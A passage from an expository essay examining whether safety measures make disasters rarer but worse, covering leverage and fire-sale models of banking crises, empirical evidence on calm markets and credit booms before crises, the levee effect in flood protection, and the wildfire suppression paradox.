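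Experts ignore the harm they cause each other. Take a hundred identical banks, each with leverage of 20, and suppose a forced sale by any one of them lowers prices by 0.01%. The seller loses 0.2% of its capital, which it can reasonably disregard when deciding how much to borrow, but each of the other 99 banks loses just as much. If all hundred sell, prices fall by 1% and every bank loses a fifth of its capital. Economists call the harm to other banks a *fire-sale externality*. According to the 2011 draft, it leads experts to borrow more than a planner would choose for them.

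But each expert also has a reason to be careful when the others are not. The more leveraged the others are, the further prices will fall in a crisis, and the more an expert can gain by having cash when it comes. This helps explain why leverage in the example increases only about fivefold while exogenous risk falls a hundredfold.

The model differs from Minsky's theory in a second way. According to Minsky's second theorem, a long period of prosperity makes an economy fragile. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, good luck makes the economy safer, because gains add to the experts' net worth until they start paying themselves. The economy is then as far from a crisis as it ever gets, and ten more good years do not move it any closer. Brunnermeier and Sannikov show that an economy with smaller shocks has thinner safety margins, but they don't claim that margins get thinner as a calm period goes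 on.

In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, leverage is lowest in the normal state and rises in a crisis, because losses reduce the experts' wealth faster than they sell assets. Adrian and Boyarchenko count this against the model, since the book leverage of real banks rises in good times. Leverage also rises in good times in their own model, which likewise does not assume that anyone forgets past crises. However, its banks are short-sighted. They care only about their immediate return and always borrow up to the limit, whereas Brunnermeier and Sannikov's experts plan for the whole future.

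### What the result depends on

Experts in the model cannot insure themselves against shocks that hit the whole economy. If they could pass these shocks on to households, a fall in the value of capital would no longer force experts in particular to sell, and the instability would disappear. Brunnermeier and Sannikov defend the assumption by arguing that it is hard in practice to identify and hedge every such risk.

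The assets must also be worth much less to whoever buys them in a crisis. This loss of value matters more than the size of the shocks. When Brunnermeier and Sannikov made households even worse at using capital, the highest endogenous risk rose significantly. Forced sales do little damage when many competent buyers have spare cash. Even in a version of the model where everyone dislikes risk, the economy is still fairly quiet near its normal state and turbulent below it, although it is less likely to get stuck in a slump.

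The rise in leverage depends heavily on cheap debt. In one variant, experts can suffer individual losses large enough to bankrupt them, and lenders have to pay to check what is left. Lenders therefore charge experts a premium that rises with leverage. When this premium is one percentage point at leverage of 2, two points at leverage of 3, and so on, leverage in the normal state is about 1.4 whether exogenous risk is 10% or 0.01%, so it no longer builds up as risk falls. This premium is steep for experts whose discount rate is only one point above the interest rate, and a smaller one would restrain them less. Still, the volatility paradox in its older meaning should be weak wherever lenders charge heavily for leverage.

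The same variant produces a second paradox, in which experts make the economy more vulnerable to shocks that hit all of them at once by insuring one another against their individual losses, as banks try to do with securitization and credit derivatives. The insurance stops individual bankruptcies, so loans become cheap again and experts go back to high leverage. At exogenous risk of 10%, leverage rises from 1.4 to 2.1.

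The problem is also hard to correct by regulation. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, crude limits on leverage often did more harm than good. Forcing experts to hold on to their profits for longer improved welfare slightly if the restriction was mild, but reduced it if the restriction was strict. Crises became less frequent but more severe, because the policy pushed up the price of capital in good times, which then had further to fall.

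Lower exogenous risk can make people better off even if it does not end crises. In the main version of the model, people are risk-neutral, so they do not mind volatility in itself. They lose out when households hold capital that experts could use better, when low prices discourage investment, and when experts put off spending to protect their cushion. Lower risk clearly reduces the first of these losses, because households hold capital for much less of the time. But with exogenous risk of 1%, total welfare in the normal state is still only about 93% of what it would be if experts could raise money freely. So the example supports the offset claim and not the backfire claim, at least for the people in the model. Brunnermeier and Sannikov warn that a real crisis also hurts people who are not in the model, such as workers who lose their jobs.

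Adrian and Boyarchenko also find that leverage can both help and harm households. Tightening the risk limit in their model at first makes households better off, because banks fail less often, and then worse off, because banks invest less and bear less risk on their behalf. If the banks' leverage never changes, they never fail and do not amplify shocks. Yet households can be better off with banks that borrow more in calm times and occasionally fail, because the economy grows faster between failures.

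## Whether calm markets have preceded financial crises

In Adrian and Boyarchenko's model, low volatility is a warning sign of a crisis. Testing this against history requires long records, because a typical developed country has a banking crisis only about once every 37 years. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) therefore collected monthly stock prices for 60 countries as far back as the records allow, starting in 1800 for Britain and the United States. They matched these prices with a list of 259 banking crises up to 2010, but their table of volatility in the years before each crisis includes only about 110 of them.

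### Two centuries of stock prices

Danielsson and colleagues measured a year's volatility as the standard deviation of its twelve monthly inflation-adjusted returns. An annual volatility of 25% would be very low for Turkey, where the average is over 50%, but high for a typical developed country, where the average is 16%. So they compared each country's volatility with its own slow-moving trend, calculated without later data. They measured calm as how far volatility fell below that trend, averaged over the previous five years.

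With controls for income, inflation, government debt and political institutions, the level of volatility did not predict banking crises, but volatility below its trend did. Each percentage point below trend raised the probability that a crisis would begin in a given year by about one percentage point, from about 3% to 4% for a typical country. An increase of that size could matter to a regulator, but it would hardly help anyone predict whether a crisis will start next year.

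The effect was 0.64 points when Danielsson and colleagues measured calm over one year, 1.01 over five years and 0.84 over ten. Over eleven years it was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that people get used to a long calm and stop taking extra risk because of it. A more mundane explanation is that the trend itself drifts down during a long calm, so the calm no longer counts as unusual. Either way, the result concerns calm periods of several years and is little evidence for or against the waves of several decades that some of Minsky's followers expect.

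The evidence that calm specifically is dangerous is weaker than the headline result suggests. Unusually high volatility also seemed to raise the risk, by 0.66 points, but this estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant or to be reliably distinguished from the effect of low volatility. A simpler model, in which any departure from the trend is dangerous, fits the data almost as well. The study does rule out the common assumption that crises simply become more likely as volatility rises. Many official warning indicators rest on that assumption, according to a Federal Reserve (2018) note on the research, although volatility often peaks only when a crisis is under way.

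The pattern also depends on the kind of crisis. In an earlier version of the paper, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2016) found that both high and low volatility made stock market crises more likely, but neither had much effect on currency crises.

### Credit booms

In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Schularick and Taylor (2012) used records from 1870 to 2008 to show that fast growth in lending, a warning sign that does not involve volatility, predicts financial crises. The effect is modest. When annual credit growth is one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crisis in the next five years rises by 2.8 percentage points.

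In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues found nearly the same result for 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, and a much stronger one when they added asset prices. They sorted country-years by how fast business debt had grown relative to GDP over three years and by how much stock prices had risen. The table gives the share of country-years in each group that were followed by a crisis within three years.

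| Growth in business debt | Stock prices in the bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Middle fifth | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Highest fifth | 19% | 19% | 45% |

Greenwood and colleagues call the bottom right corner the "red zone". A similar zone for households, where household debt and house prices both grow fast, was followed by a crisis within three years 37% of the time. A crisis followed in 15 of the 19 cases where a country was in both zones at once.

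A red zone is a boom rather than a period of calm. Stock prices have to rise by roughly 30% after inflation over three years to reach the top third, and the rise can be smooth or volatile. A country with quiet markets, flat prices and little new borrowing is far from the red zone. These results support Minsky's account of debt-financed booms more directly than the claim that calm is dangerous.

### Whether calm adds anything to credit

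If calm causes crises only by encouraging lending, volatility adds nothing to a forecast that already accounts for credit growth. The same is true if calm merely accompanies credit booms. So if volatility had added nothing, that would not have shown that calm was harmless.

But low volatility did improve forecasts. Danielsson and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it rates a random crisis year as riskier than a random ordinary year, so a coin toss scores 50%. Schularick and Taylor's credit model had scored 72%. On the same sample, low volatility alone scored 80%, and low volatility and credit growth together scored 85%. Low volatility also remained a significant predictor when Danielsson and colleagues controlled for how far credit was above its trend, or for interest rates.

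The scores may make the forecasts look better than they are, because the main model adjusts separately for every decade and region, and nobody knows in advance whether the coming decade will be a bad one. Without these adjustments, the model's fit drops from about 11% to 3%, though low volatility is still significant.

Bank leverage may explain what calm adds to the risk of a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues found that long periods of low volatility came before unusually high credit in 37 countries since the 1960s, and before unusually high leverage in the financial sector in 31 countries since the 1980s. The link with leverage held after they controlled for the amount of credit, as expected if low measured risk loosens banks' own limits. However, that test used only 118 observations, and leverage also seemed to rise after unusually high volatility.

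Calm therefore seems to do more than accompany credit booms, but these regressions can't establish that it causes them. Good economic news, for example, could both steady share prices and make banks more willing to lend.

### The Great Moderation

From the mid-1980s to 2007, output, employment and inflation fluctuated much less in the United States and other rich countries than in earlier decades. Economists called this the Great Moderation. Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in a 2004 speech that better monetary policy was probably an important reason for it.

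The period before the 2007–2009 crises is the most popular example of dangerous calm, but the economy was calmer than the markets. Average stock market volatility across countries was higher in 1985–2006 than in any of the earlier periods that Danielsson and colleagues examined. Markets became unusually quiet only between 2003 and 2007, as the National Bank of Belgium (2018) noted. In the fifteen countries that Danielsson and colleagues list as having crises in 2007–2009, volatility averaged 0.8 points below trend over the previous five years.

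Debt had been building up for longer. In Schularick and Taylor's data, the financial sector's leverage rose strongly in the second half of the twentieth century, according to NBER's *Credit Booms and Financial Instability* (2010). The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, meaning that over three years household debt had risen by more than 7.6% of GDP and house prices by more than 13% after inflation. By 2007 about a third of the countries in Greenwood and colleagues' sample were in each of the two red zones. Their model puts the risk of a US crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006, although they estimated the model with data that included the crisis itself.

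Some economists argued before the 2008 crisis that stable growth changes financial practices in ways that make later instability more likely. *Inside Money, Procyclical Leverage, and Banking Catastrophes* (2014) lists Andrew Crockett in 2000 and Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe in 2002 among them. Borio and Lowe also showed that fast growth in credit and asset prices came before banking crises in 34 countries. Even so, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who both served as Treasury secretary, maintained after 2008 that nobody could reliably predict such crises.

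The Great Moderation fits the idea that a steady economy encourages borrowing, but it is poor evidence that crises follow calm markets, because markets were calm for only its last few years.

### Calm without crises and crises without calm

The years from 1949 to 1972 are the clearest counterexample. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, stock volatility fell well below its interwar level, yet there were almost no banking crises. (Danielsson and colleagues' list includes Uruguay in 1971, although they write that there were none.) Governments regulated banks heavily and restricted cross-border flows of money, so banks had few ways to increase their leverage in response to calm. This suggests that calm is dangerous only when lenders are free to respond to it.

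The pattern also does not hold before the First World War. Volatility under the gold standard was the lowest in the dataset, and banking crises were common, but low volatility did not predict them between 1800 and 1913. The estimated relationship is slightly in the opposite direction. Danielsson and colleagues attribute this to stock markets mattering much less to the economy then, and to most banks being partnerships, whose owners had different incentives. That is plausible, but it leaves the finding resting on the last hundred years of a two-hundred-year dataset.

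Many crises did not follow calm markets. Danielsson and colleagues grouped the crises into 48 episodes and found that volatility in the preceding five years was on average 0.53 points below trend, which is just statistically significant. But it was below trend in only 27 episodes and above trend in the other 21, including Japan's crisis of 1992 and the Scandinavian crisis of 1987–1991. If volatility were equally likely to be above or below trend before each episode, it would be below trend in at least 27 of the 48 nearly a quarter of the time.

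The average is negative because of six episodes, three in Argentina and one each in Indonesia, Mexico and Peru. Without those episodes, volatility before a crisis was slightly above trend. Argentina and Peru had also been through extreme inflation, so volatility there could be far below trend and still be high by the standards of most countries. This simple comparison leaves out the controls used in the main regressions, so it does not overturn their results, but it shows that little of the pattern is visible without those controls.

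A more recent crisis, the failures of American regional banks in 2023, fits the claim better. *Time-Varying Volatility of Bank Betas* (2025) estimated how strongly banks' interest income and expenses respond to interest rates. This sensitivity was steadiest in the years of near-zero rates after 2008 and became much less steady around the time of the failures. A single case can't show that the calm caused the failures.

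### Few crises and many choices

Greenwood and colleagues had data on only 50 crises, and 18 of them came without a red zone of either kind in the previous three years. A looser "yellow zone" would have caught 41 of the 50, but four out of five of its warnings would have been false.

The observations also provide less evidence than they would if they were independent. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, so one boom and one crisis count as three correct warnings. The same boom was under way in many other countries. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for both kinds of overlap. In one of their main tests, the result was still strong, although the *t*-statistic, which measures how clearly a result stands out from chance, fell from 5.6 to 3.1.

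Researchers also choose their definitions after the crises have happened. Greenwood and colleagues set the red zone's borders using the whole sample. When they used only data available at the time, the extra risk fell from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business red zone and from 30 to 24 in the household red zone, so hindsight accounts for some, but not most, of the effect.

Deciding what counts as a crisis is harder. Danielsson and colleagues used a list that includes British banking crises in 1984 and 1995, both of which are missing from the list that Greenwood and colleagues preferred. The 1995 entry is the collapse of a single bank, Barings, yet it has the same weight among the 48 episodes as the crisis of 2007–2009. When Danielsson and colleagues switched to a stricter list, which covers 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006, low volatility no longer predicted crises. They attribute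 this to the small number of crises in that sample, since their usual list also gave no significant result for the same countries and years.

Danielsson (2024) argues in *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* that prices behave differently after each crisis because people then watch for whatever caused it. If so, even two centuries of data on crises would be a limited guide to the next one.

### Growth after calm periods

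The long-run volatility study counts crises without measuring their size, so it can test only the first half of the claim that crises become rarer but worse. Its main finding, that crises become more likely after several calm years, goes against that half. The best support for the claim comes from research on credit. *Growth and Risk Tradeoff*, by Gadea Rivas, Laeven and Pérez-Quiros, found that fast credit growth makes expansions last longer but tends to make the following recessions deeper.

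Choosing between the offset and backfire claims requires weighing both the benefits and the harms of calm. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2022), in *The impact of risk cycles on business cycles*, did this for economic growth using data since 1900. They measured how long volatility had been low around the world and followed each country's growth for the next five years. A typical-sized increase in this measure raised growth at first and reduced it in the second year, but the economy still gained 0.7% overall. In the tenth of cases with the fastest credit growth, the downturn was three times as large and the economy lost 0.65% overall. The overall effect also became negative when the calm had lasted very long.

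They tried to isolate the effect of calm using changes in perceived risk that came from events such as natural disasters, and growth again rose and then fell. These estimates are still uncertain. *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) shows that the statistical method they used can understate the damage from financial crises.

For financial markets, this evidence supports the offset claim best of the three, because the later downturn usually cancels only part of the earlier gain. It supports the backfire claim only for very long periods of calm and for countries where credit is already growing exceptionally fast.

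## The levee effect

Floods are a simpler case than financial crises because householders have no influence over the rain, whereas lenders can cause a crash. The *levee effect* is the tendency of people to build more and prepare less on land behind a levee, so that a flood that gets past it does more damage. The idea goes back to the American geographer Gilbert White, whose doctoral dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), criticized his country's heavy reliance on levees and dams. His main point, as he described it in an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Gilbert F. White*, was the broader need to consider every available way of dealing with floods and estimate the good and bad consequences of each.

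After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Burby's *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) called the same pattern the *safe development paradox*. Burby argued that the federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make hazardous areas safer. This is the claim that protection makes disasters rarer but worse, and it leaves open whether New Orleans lost more over the decades than it would have without its levees.

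### What changes behind a levee

The most visible change is new building, which is sometimes the whole purpose of the levee. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016), Nicholas Pinter of the University of California, Davis, gave the example of Natomas, a Sacramento neighborhood where the levees were meant to encourage billions of dollars' worth of construction. He said developers keep the profits and the local tax base grows, while residents and taxpayers across the state and the country bear the long-term risk.

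People behind a levee also take fewer precautions of their own. *The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) points out that Dutch households behind the dikes do little to protect their homes, while those outside the dikes often live in raised houses. In the United States, part of the reason is legal. Rules on flood insurance and construction apply inside the official "100-year floodplain". Once a levee meets the standard of the national flood insurance program, floodplain management behind it ends, as Larry Buss of the Army Corps of Engineers explained in *Unnatural Disaster* (2008). A builder there may put up an ordinary house because the rules no longer require a raised one, even without having judged the flood risk.

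People also forget past floods. *Socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90% of whom named their own experience of flooding as the main reason they were aware of the risk. Only 5% mentioned official information. A levee that stops small floods therefore also prevents most of the experiences that make people aware of the risk.

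Finally, each flood creates demand for a higher levee. After the Mississippi flood of 1927, The New Republic's *Can Floods Be Prevented* complained that the authorities had raised the levees after every bad flood, about once every six years, and that the next flood had almost always broken through or flowed over them. The more people build behind a levee, the easier it is to justify raising it again. The review *Sociohydrology* describes this happening in New Orleans over many decades.

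Builders may even count on government protection. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) quotes the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who observed in 1977 that a rational person will build on a floodplain if he knows that the government will protect the houses once they are there. Like a banker who expects a rescue, he takes the risk knowingly. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that cannot commit to a long-term plan protects 1.34% of neighborhoods, compared with 0.46% for one that can.

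### A tenfold example

Suppose a town has $100 million of property on a floodplain. It floods on average one year in 20, and a typical flood destroys a fifth of the property, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. A levee cuts the chance of a flood to 1 in 200, and people start building behind it. Since floods are now a tenth as likely, property has to grow tenfold, to $1 billion, before the expected loss returns to $1 million a year. If it grows only fivefold, the next flood will cost $100 million, five times as much as earlier floods, and many people will blame the levee. But over 200 years the town can expect to lose $100 million in one flood, instead of $200 million in ten floods without the levee. A record loss therefore does not prove that the levee was a mistake, because the levee can also be expected to have prevented nine other floods.

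The tenfold threshold is too low if the town would have grown without the levee. If property had doubled anyway, the expected loss without the levee would now be $2 million a year, and property would have to grow twentyfold with the levee to match it. If property grows by 3% a year with the levee and would have grown by 2% without it, it would take more than two centuries to reach ten times what it would otherwise have been.

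Two other factors lower the threshold. The floods that get past a levee are the deepest ones, and if they destroy 60% of the property instead of 20%, growth of 3.3 times is enough. Levees also raise the river, since water that would have spread over the floodplain stays in the channel. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite a study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa in which levees raised high water levels considerably.

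Levees can have mixed effects even before anyone builds new houses behind them. *Behind the Levee*, a UC Davis study of a district on the Mississippi, found that levees increased the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them but still prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district as a whole.

### A model of memory, settlement and levees

Di Baldassarre and colleagues combined these processes in a model of an imaginary town, WetTown. The town's size, its distance from the river, the height of its levee and its residents' awareness of floods all affect one another.

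WetTown grows by up to 2% a year if it is right beside the river, and not at all if it is 5 kilometers away. When a flood comes, the share of the town destroyed is

*F* = 1 − *e*^(−*w* / 0.01*D*),

where *w* is the height of the water in meters and *D* is the town's distance from the river in meters. Ten meters of water destroys 39% of a town that is 2,000 meters away and 63% of one that is 1,000 meters away.

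After a flood, residents' awareness of flood risk jumps in proportion to the damage. If they raise the levee, the jump is half as large, because the higher levee reassures them. They raise the levee if the flood cost them more than the work would and they can still afford it. Awareness then fades by about 5% a year, halving in roughly 14 years. The town moves away from the river while awareness is high and moves back as it fades.

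The researchers ran the model for 2,000 years with the same series of high waters and three prices for levees. When levees are very expensive, WetTown never builds one. It floods at every high water but stays at a distance from the river and loses a smaller share of its property each time. When levees are cheap, it builds one after the first flood, moves closer to the river, and has rare disasters instead of frequent small floods.

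The town with cheap levees grows the least of the three if its levees lose nearly half their height in 200 years. If they lose only about 5%, it grows the most, although its rare floods are even more destructive. So in the model, as in the tenfold example, the town with the worst floods can also be the one that does best.

However, the model cannot show that the levee effect is real, because Di Baldassarre and colleagues built fading memory and false reassurance into it. They call it an "educated hypothesis". Some of the damage also comes from the levee's effect on the river rather than from residents' behavior. In these runs, a levee raises high water by half its own height, so a 10-meter levee keeps out only water that would have stayed below 5 meters without it.

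The researchers' real example is Occhiobello, an Italian town on the Po, where the population grew as the levees rose. Growth stopped abruptly when the levee failed in 1951 and resumed after the town got higher levees. This fits the model, but so would many other histories of a growing town. Communities can also learn lasting lessons from floods. A later paper, *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015), describes both the levee effect and an opposite process, in which communities respond to a flood with warning systems and better land-use planning.

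### Protected and unprotected land compared

The Jamuna River in Bangladesh comes close to a natural experiment, because since the 1960s a levee has protected its right bank but not its left. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compares a district on each side. The protected district had 1,730 people per square kilometer and was gaining 22 a year, while the unprotected one had 1,100 and was gaining 10. The paper also compares two towns on the right bank that had grown at similar rates before the levee, and finds that the town with stronger protection grew much faster afterwards.

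In 2017 the river reached a record height and flooded similar shares of the protected and unprotected land. Ferdous and colleagues found that the flood killed 3 people per 100,000 in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. In the towns, the rates were 2 where protection was stronger and 1 where it was weaker. They suggest that people behind the levee were less prepared. But the four areas had fewer than half a million inhabitants in total, so these rates amount to about nine deaths, and one or two more deaths in the less protected areas would have removed most of the difference. The researchers advise caution, and also note that the protected areas suffered less damage in ordinary years and had grown richer.

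The evidence that levees encourage building is firmer. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimated that new levees in the United States increased the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used records of thousands of American levees and about 70 years of land-use data. On average, urban growth accelerated more on the floodplain behind a new levee than in the surrounding county, though in some counties growth slowed after the levee was built. The effect was stronger in the central and western states. It also seems to have weakened or even reversed over time, which the researchers attribute to better regulation. They measured the spread of urban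 land, so their results do not show how much more a flood would cost.

### Whether levees cause the growth

Governments choose levee sites deliberately. If they build levees where they expect a town to expand, the land behind them will fill up faster than other land even if the levees make no difference. Natomas is an awkward case for measuring the effect because the plan to build houses was the reason for the levee. The houses might never have been built without it, but their number is weak evidence that it made anyone careless.

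Settlements also spread onto floodplains without levees. In a blog post on a study of communities around the world, the World Bank explains that the safest land fills up first, which pushes new development onto riverbeds and floodplains.

Ouazad and Kahn made the most thorough attempt to deal with this problem. They followed neighborhoods in 59 American metropolitan areas from 1940 to 2010. The Flood Control Act of 1936 had started the largest levee program in the country's history, and the Army Corps of Engineers tended to protect low-lying neighborhoods that in 1940 had cheaper houses, fewer people and a larger share of Black residents. Because the levees did not simply go to wealthy, growing neighborhoods, a naive comparison could understate their effect as easily as exaggerate it.

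By 1960, house values behind the levees had gained about 15% relative to other neighborhoods in the same county, and the gain later settled at about 9%. The results for population depend on the method. In the same comparison, the protected neighborhoods had more people and housing for about four decades but fewer of both by 2000 and 2010. When Ouazad and Kahn looked only at neighborhoods close to the edge of a protected area, where the official status changes suddenly but the physical risk does not, the protected side became denser throughout the period.

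The rise in prices is therefore a more reliable finding than the rise in population, but it is a poor measure of exposure because the price of a house includes the price of its land, which remains after a flood.

A study of flood maps instead of levees found even less sign of an effect on recent growth. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) argues that the maps encourage people to build just outside the official line, where the rules stop. Land within 250 meters of the line does hold 24% of all development in the counties studied. But between 2001 and 2019 the developed area there grew by 18%, no faster than in places much farther away, where it grew by 17% to 20%. Development may be concentrated near the line mostly because towns have always grown up near rivers.

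### How much of the benefit people cancel

Haer and colleagues simulated the whole European Union up to 2050 to compare the added damage with the damage prevented. In the simulation, regional governments weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether to raise their dikes, and households decide whether to flood-proof their homes. Households overestimate the risk just after a flood and underestimate it later. In one scenario governments act only after a flood, and in the other they review their dikes every six years.

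With regular reviews, expected damage to homes in 2050 is about €4.5 billion a year, compared with €10 billion if governments wait for floods. But an extreme flood does 4.4% to 8.6% more damage on average, depending on how rare it is. This is mainly because only 36% of residential buildings have protection of their own, compared with 39% when governments wait.

An 8.6% increase in damage per flood could cancel the benefit of the dikes only if they made floods less than 8% rarer. In this simulation, people's responses therefore cancel only a small part of the reduction in damage from the dikes. The effect is much larger in some places, and in a few regions the damage from an extreme flood doubles.

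Haer and colleagues used data from Dutch municipalities between 1960 and 2000 to model how dikes affect where people live. These were the only data they knew of that covered the effects of both floods and dikes. When governments review their dikes regularly, 76 million people live in flood-prone areas in 2050, compared with 66 million in a projection that ignores this effect. But including the effect barely changed the expected damage per year, and doubling it raised the damage from extreme floods by about 6% on average. The simulation leaves out deaths and lost business, so rare floods could be considerably worse than these figures show.

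Simple rules can remove most of the added damage. When the simulated governments also required raised floors in new homes, the typical region's damage from an extreme flood was within 2% of what it would have been if governments had waited. When households judged the risk correctly, for example because insurers gave discounts for flood-proofing, the damage was 9% to 21% lower than if governments had waited, despite the higher dikes. Burby also concluded that local governments could reduce disaster losses through comprehensive planning, although they often give it too little attention.

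The evidence on floods supports the rarer-but-worse claim, partly for the physical reason that levees stop the small floods first. It also supports the offset claim, since levees seem to attract building and discourage precautions. The size of the offset is uncertain, but none of these studies found growth close to the tenfold increase in the example. The backfire claim has little support as a general statement about levees.

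Whether a levee reduces expected losses depends on what was there before. Winona, a Minnesota city of 25,000 people, already stood beside the Mississippi, and high bluffs left it little room to move. The river rose above flood stage in 10 of the first 26 years after the city completed its levee, according to Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control*, so the levee repeatedly prevented damage. On nearly empty land, by contrast, the expected loss before the levee is close to zero, and almost any building will raise it. A levee there can be worthwhile only if the extra value of building new houses there rather than on higher ground covers the cost of both the levee and the floods that will eventually get past it.

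## The wildfire suppression paradox

Putting out a forest fire leaves behind the wood and needles that would have burned, which makes later fires harder to put out. Foresters call this the *fire suppression paradox*. Suppression changes the hazard itself, whereas a levee does not change how much it rains. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution* (Hanson, 2026) dates the US federal policy of suppressing wildfires to 1910, after a single fire had spread across about 1.2 million hectares of the northern Rocky Mountains in two days.

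In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024), Kreider, Higuera and colleagues distinguished the build-up of fuel from another effect, which they named the *suppression bias*. Crews can usually stop a small fire in mild weather but not a large one in a hot wind. The fires that escape are therefore mostly the worst ones, and would be even if no extra fuel built up.

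Suppose lightning starts 100 fires a year in a forest, all the same size. Ninety start in mild weather and kill 10% of the trees in their path, and ten start in hot, windy weather and kill 70%. If nobody fights them, the average fire kills 16%. If crews put out 88 of the mild fires and none of the others, the average for the remaining twelve is 60% from the first year, although no fire burns hotter than it would have anyway. As with the levee that stops only small floods, the remaining fires are fewer and more severe on average, but they kill less than half as many trees in total.

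Fuel buildup changes the severity of fires more slowly. Suppose that after some decades a mild fire kills 30% of the trees in its path and an extreme one kills 90%. The twelve fires then kill an average of 80% of the trees in their paths. They still kill fewer trees in total than the original hundred did, unless the extra fuel also makes each fire spread over at least two-thirds more land.

### Simulating the suppression bias

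Because crews fight some fires even in remote wilderness, there is almost no untouched forest for comparison, so Kreider and colleagues used a simulation. They generated sets of 1,000 ignitions, each with a random date in a 150-day fire season and its own sequence of wind and moisture, and simulated each ignition under five policies. In one, nobody fought the fire. In three others, crews reached it after four hours, two hours or one hour. They were less likely to stop larger and more intense fires. If a fire escaped, they could still slow its cooler edges but had little effect on the hottest ones. Under the last policy, called *progressive suppression*, crews let new fires burn and then concentrated on the more intense ones. The researchers repeated this 40 times at each of 25 levels of dryness, for a total of five million simulated fires, and did the same for 25 levels of fuel.

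Each ignition has the same weather and fuel under every policy, and no fire changes the fuel available to later fires. Any difference between the policies therefore comes from selection alone.

On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the most aggressive suppression policy raised the average by 0.21 points across the levels of dryness and by 0.22 across the levels of fuel. Without suppression, it would take about 102 years of either climate change or fuel build-up to make fires that much more severe. Under the policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled, and the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. Progressive suppression made fires slightly milder than no suppression.

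The figure of 102 years depends on the assumed rates of climate change and fuel buildup. The climate rate comes from a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions, so slower warming would take more than 102 years to match the effect of the bias. The fuel rate is an average for the western United States. In a forest where fuel builds up three times as fast, it would take only 34 years to match the bias. The bias also takes full effect immediately, while fuel keeps building up, so fuel matters more the longer suppression lasts.

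Field records support the premise that crews fail mainly on extreme fires. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* covers fires in the southern Rocky Mountains from 2019 to 2023. Vegetation type explained little about whether a fire line held. Extreme conditions explained much more, and the best single predictor was how fast the fire was growing.

Suppression still reduces the total area burned. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of Catalonia, the strongest active suppression cut it by up to about 89%. With a reduction that large, the severely burned area would fall by more than three quarters even if the share of burned land that burned severely doubled. But this advantage shrinks as the climate dries, because drier weather pushes more fires past the point where crews can stop them. In Kreider and colleagues'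 simulation, the burned area doubled every 14 years under the most aggressive policy and every 39 years without suppression.

### Dry forests that used to burn often

Fuel build-up should matter most where fires used to be frequent and mild. California's lower pine and oak forests burned on average every 5 to 15 years, and the fires killed less than a quarter of the canopy, according to *Climate change and California's terrestrial biodiversity*.

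A tree that survives a fire often keeps a scar, which researchers can date from its rings. In *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used scars from 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. Between 1508 and 1899, a fire large enough to scar at least a tenth of the sites typically came every three years, and the longest gap was 12 years. Then livestock ate the grass that had carried the fires, Indigenous burning ended and crews began to put fires out. No significant fire followed for 78 years. Since 1995, about a quarter of the landscape has burned so severely that the forest is gone, most of it in the Las Conchas Fire of 2011.

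Wion and colleagues tested whether such fires could have happened before. They placed patches of severe fire, matched to the recent ones, at random on the map. Every arrangement destroyed some of the sites where scarred trees had stood for centuries, and the average loss was 38%. One weakness of this test is that scars survive only where trees did, so an old severe fire would have destroyed the evidence that it happened. But if a quarter of the landscape had burned severely every 30 years, only about 2% of it would have escaped for four centuries, and scarred trees are much more widespread than that. The study is strong evidence that fires have become more severe, but it does not show how much of the change comes from fuel and how much from drought and warming.

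Many North American forests still burn less often than they did before 1880, despite the large fires of recent decades. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests despite recent increases* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compares the fires of 1984–2022 with the fire-scar record from before 1880 at 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada. At the earlier rate, the sites would have burned 4,346 times in the recent period, but they burned 989 times, or 23% as often. In 2020, the most widespread recent fire year, 6% of the sites burned, which was the yearly average before 1880 and far below the 29% that burned in 1748. Fuel is therefore still accumulating in many of these forests.

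Since the 1970s, managers of the Gila Wilderness in New Mexico and parts of Yosemite National Park have let more fires burn, and Parks and colleagues report a lower risk of severe fire there. This is some of the best evidence that the fuel build-up is reversible, although managers did not choose these places at random.

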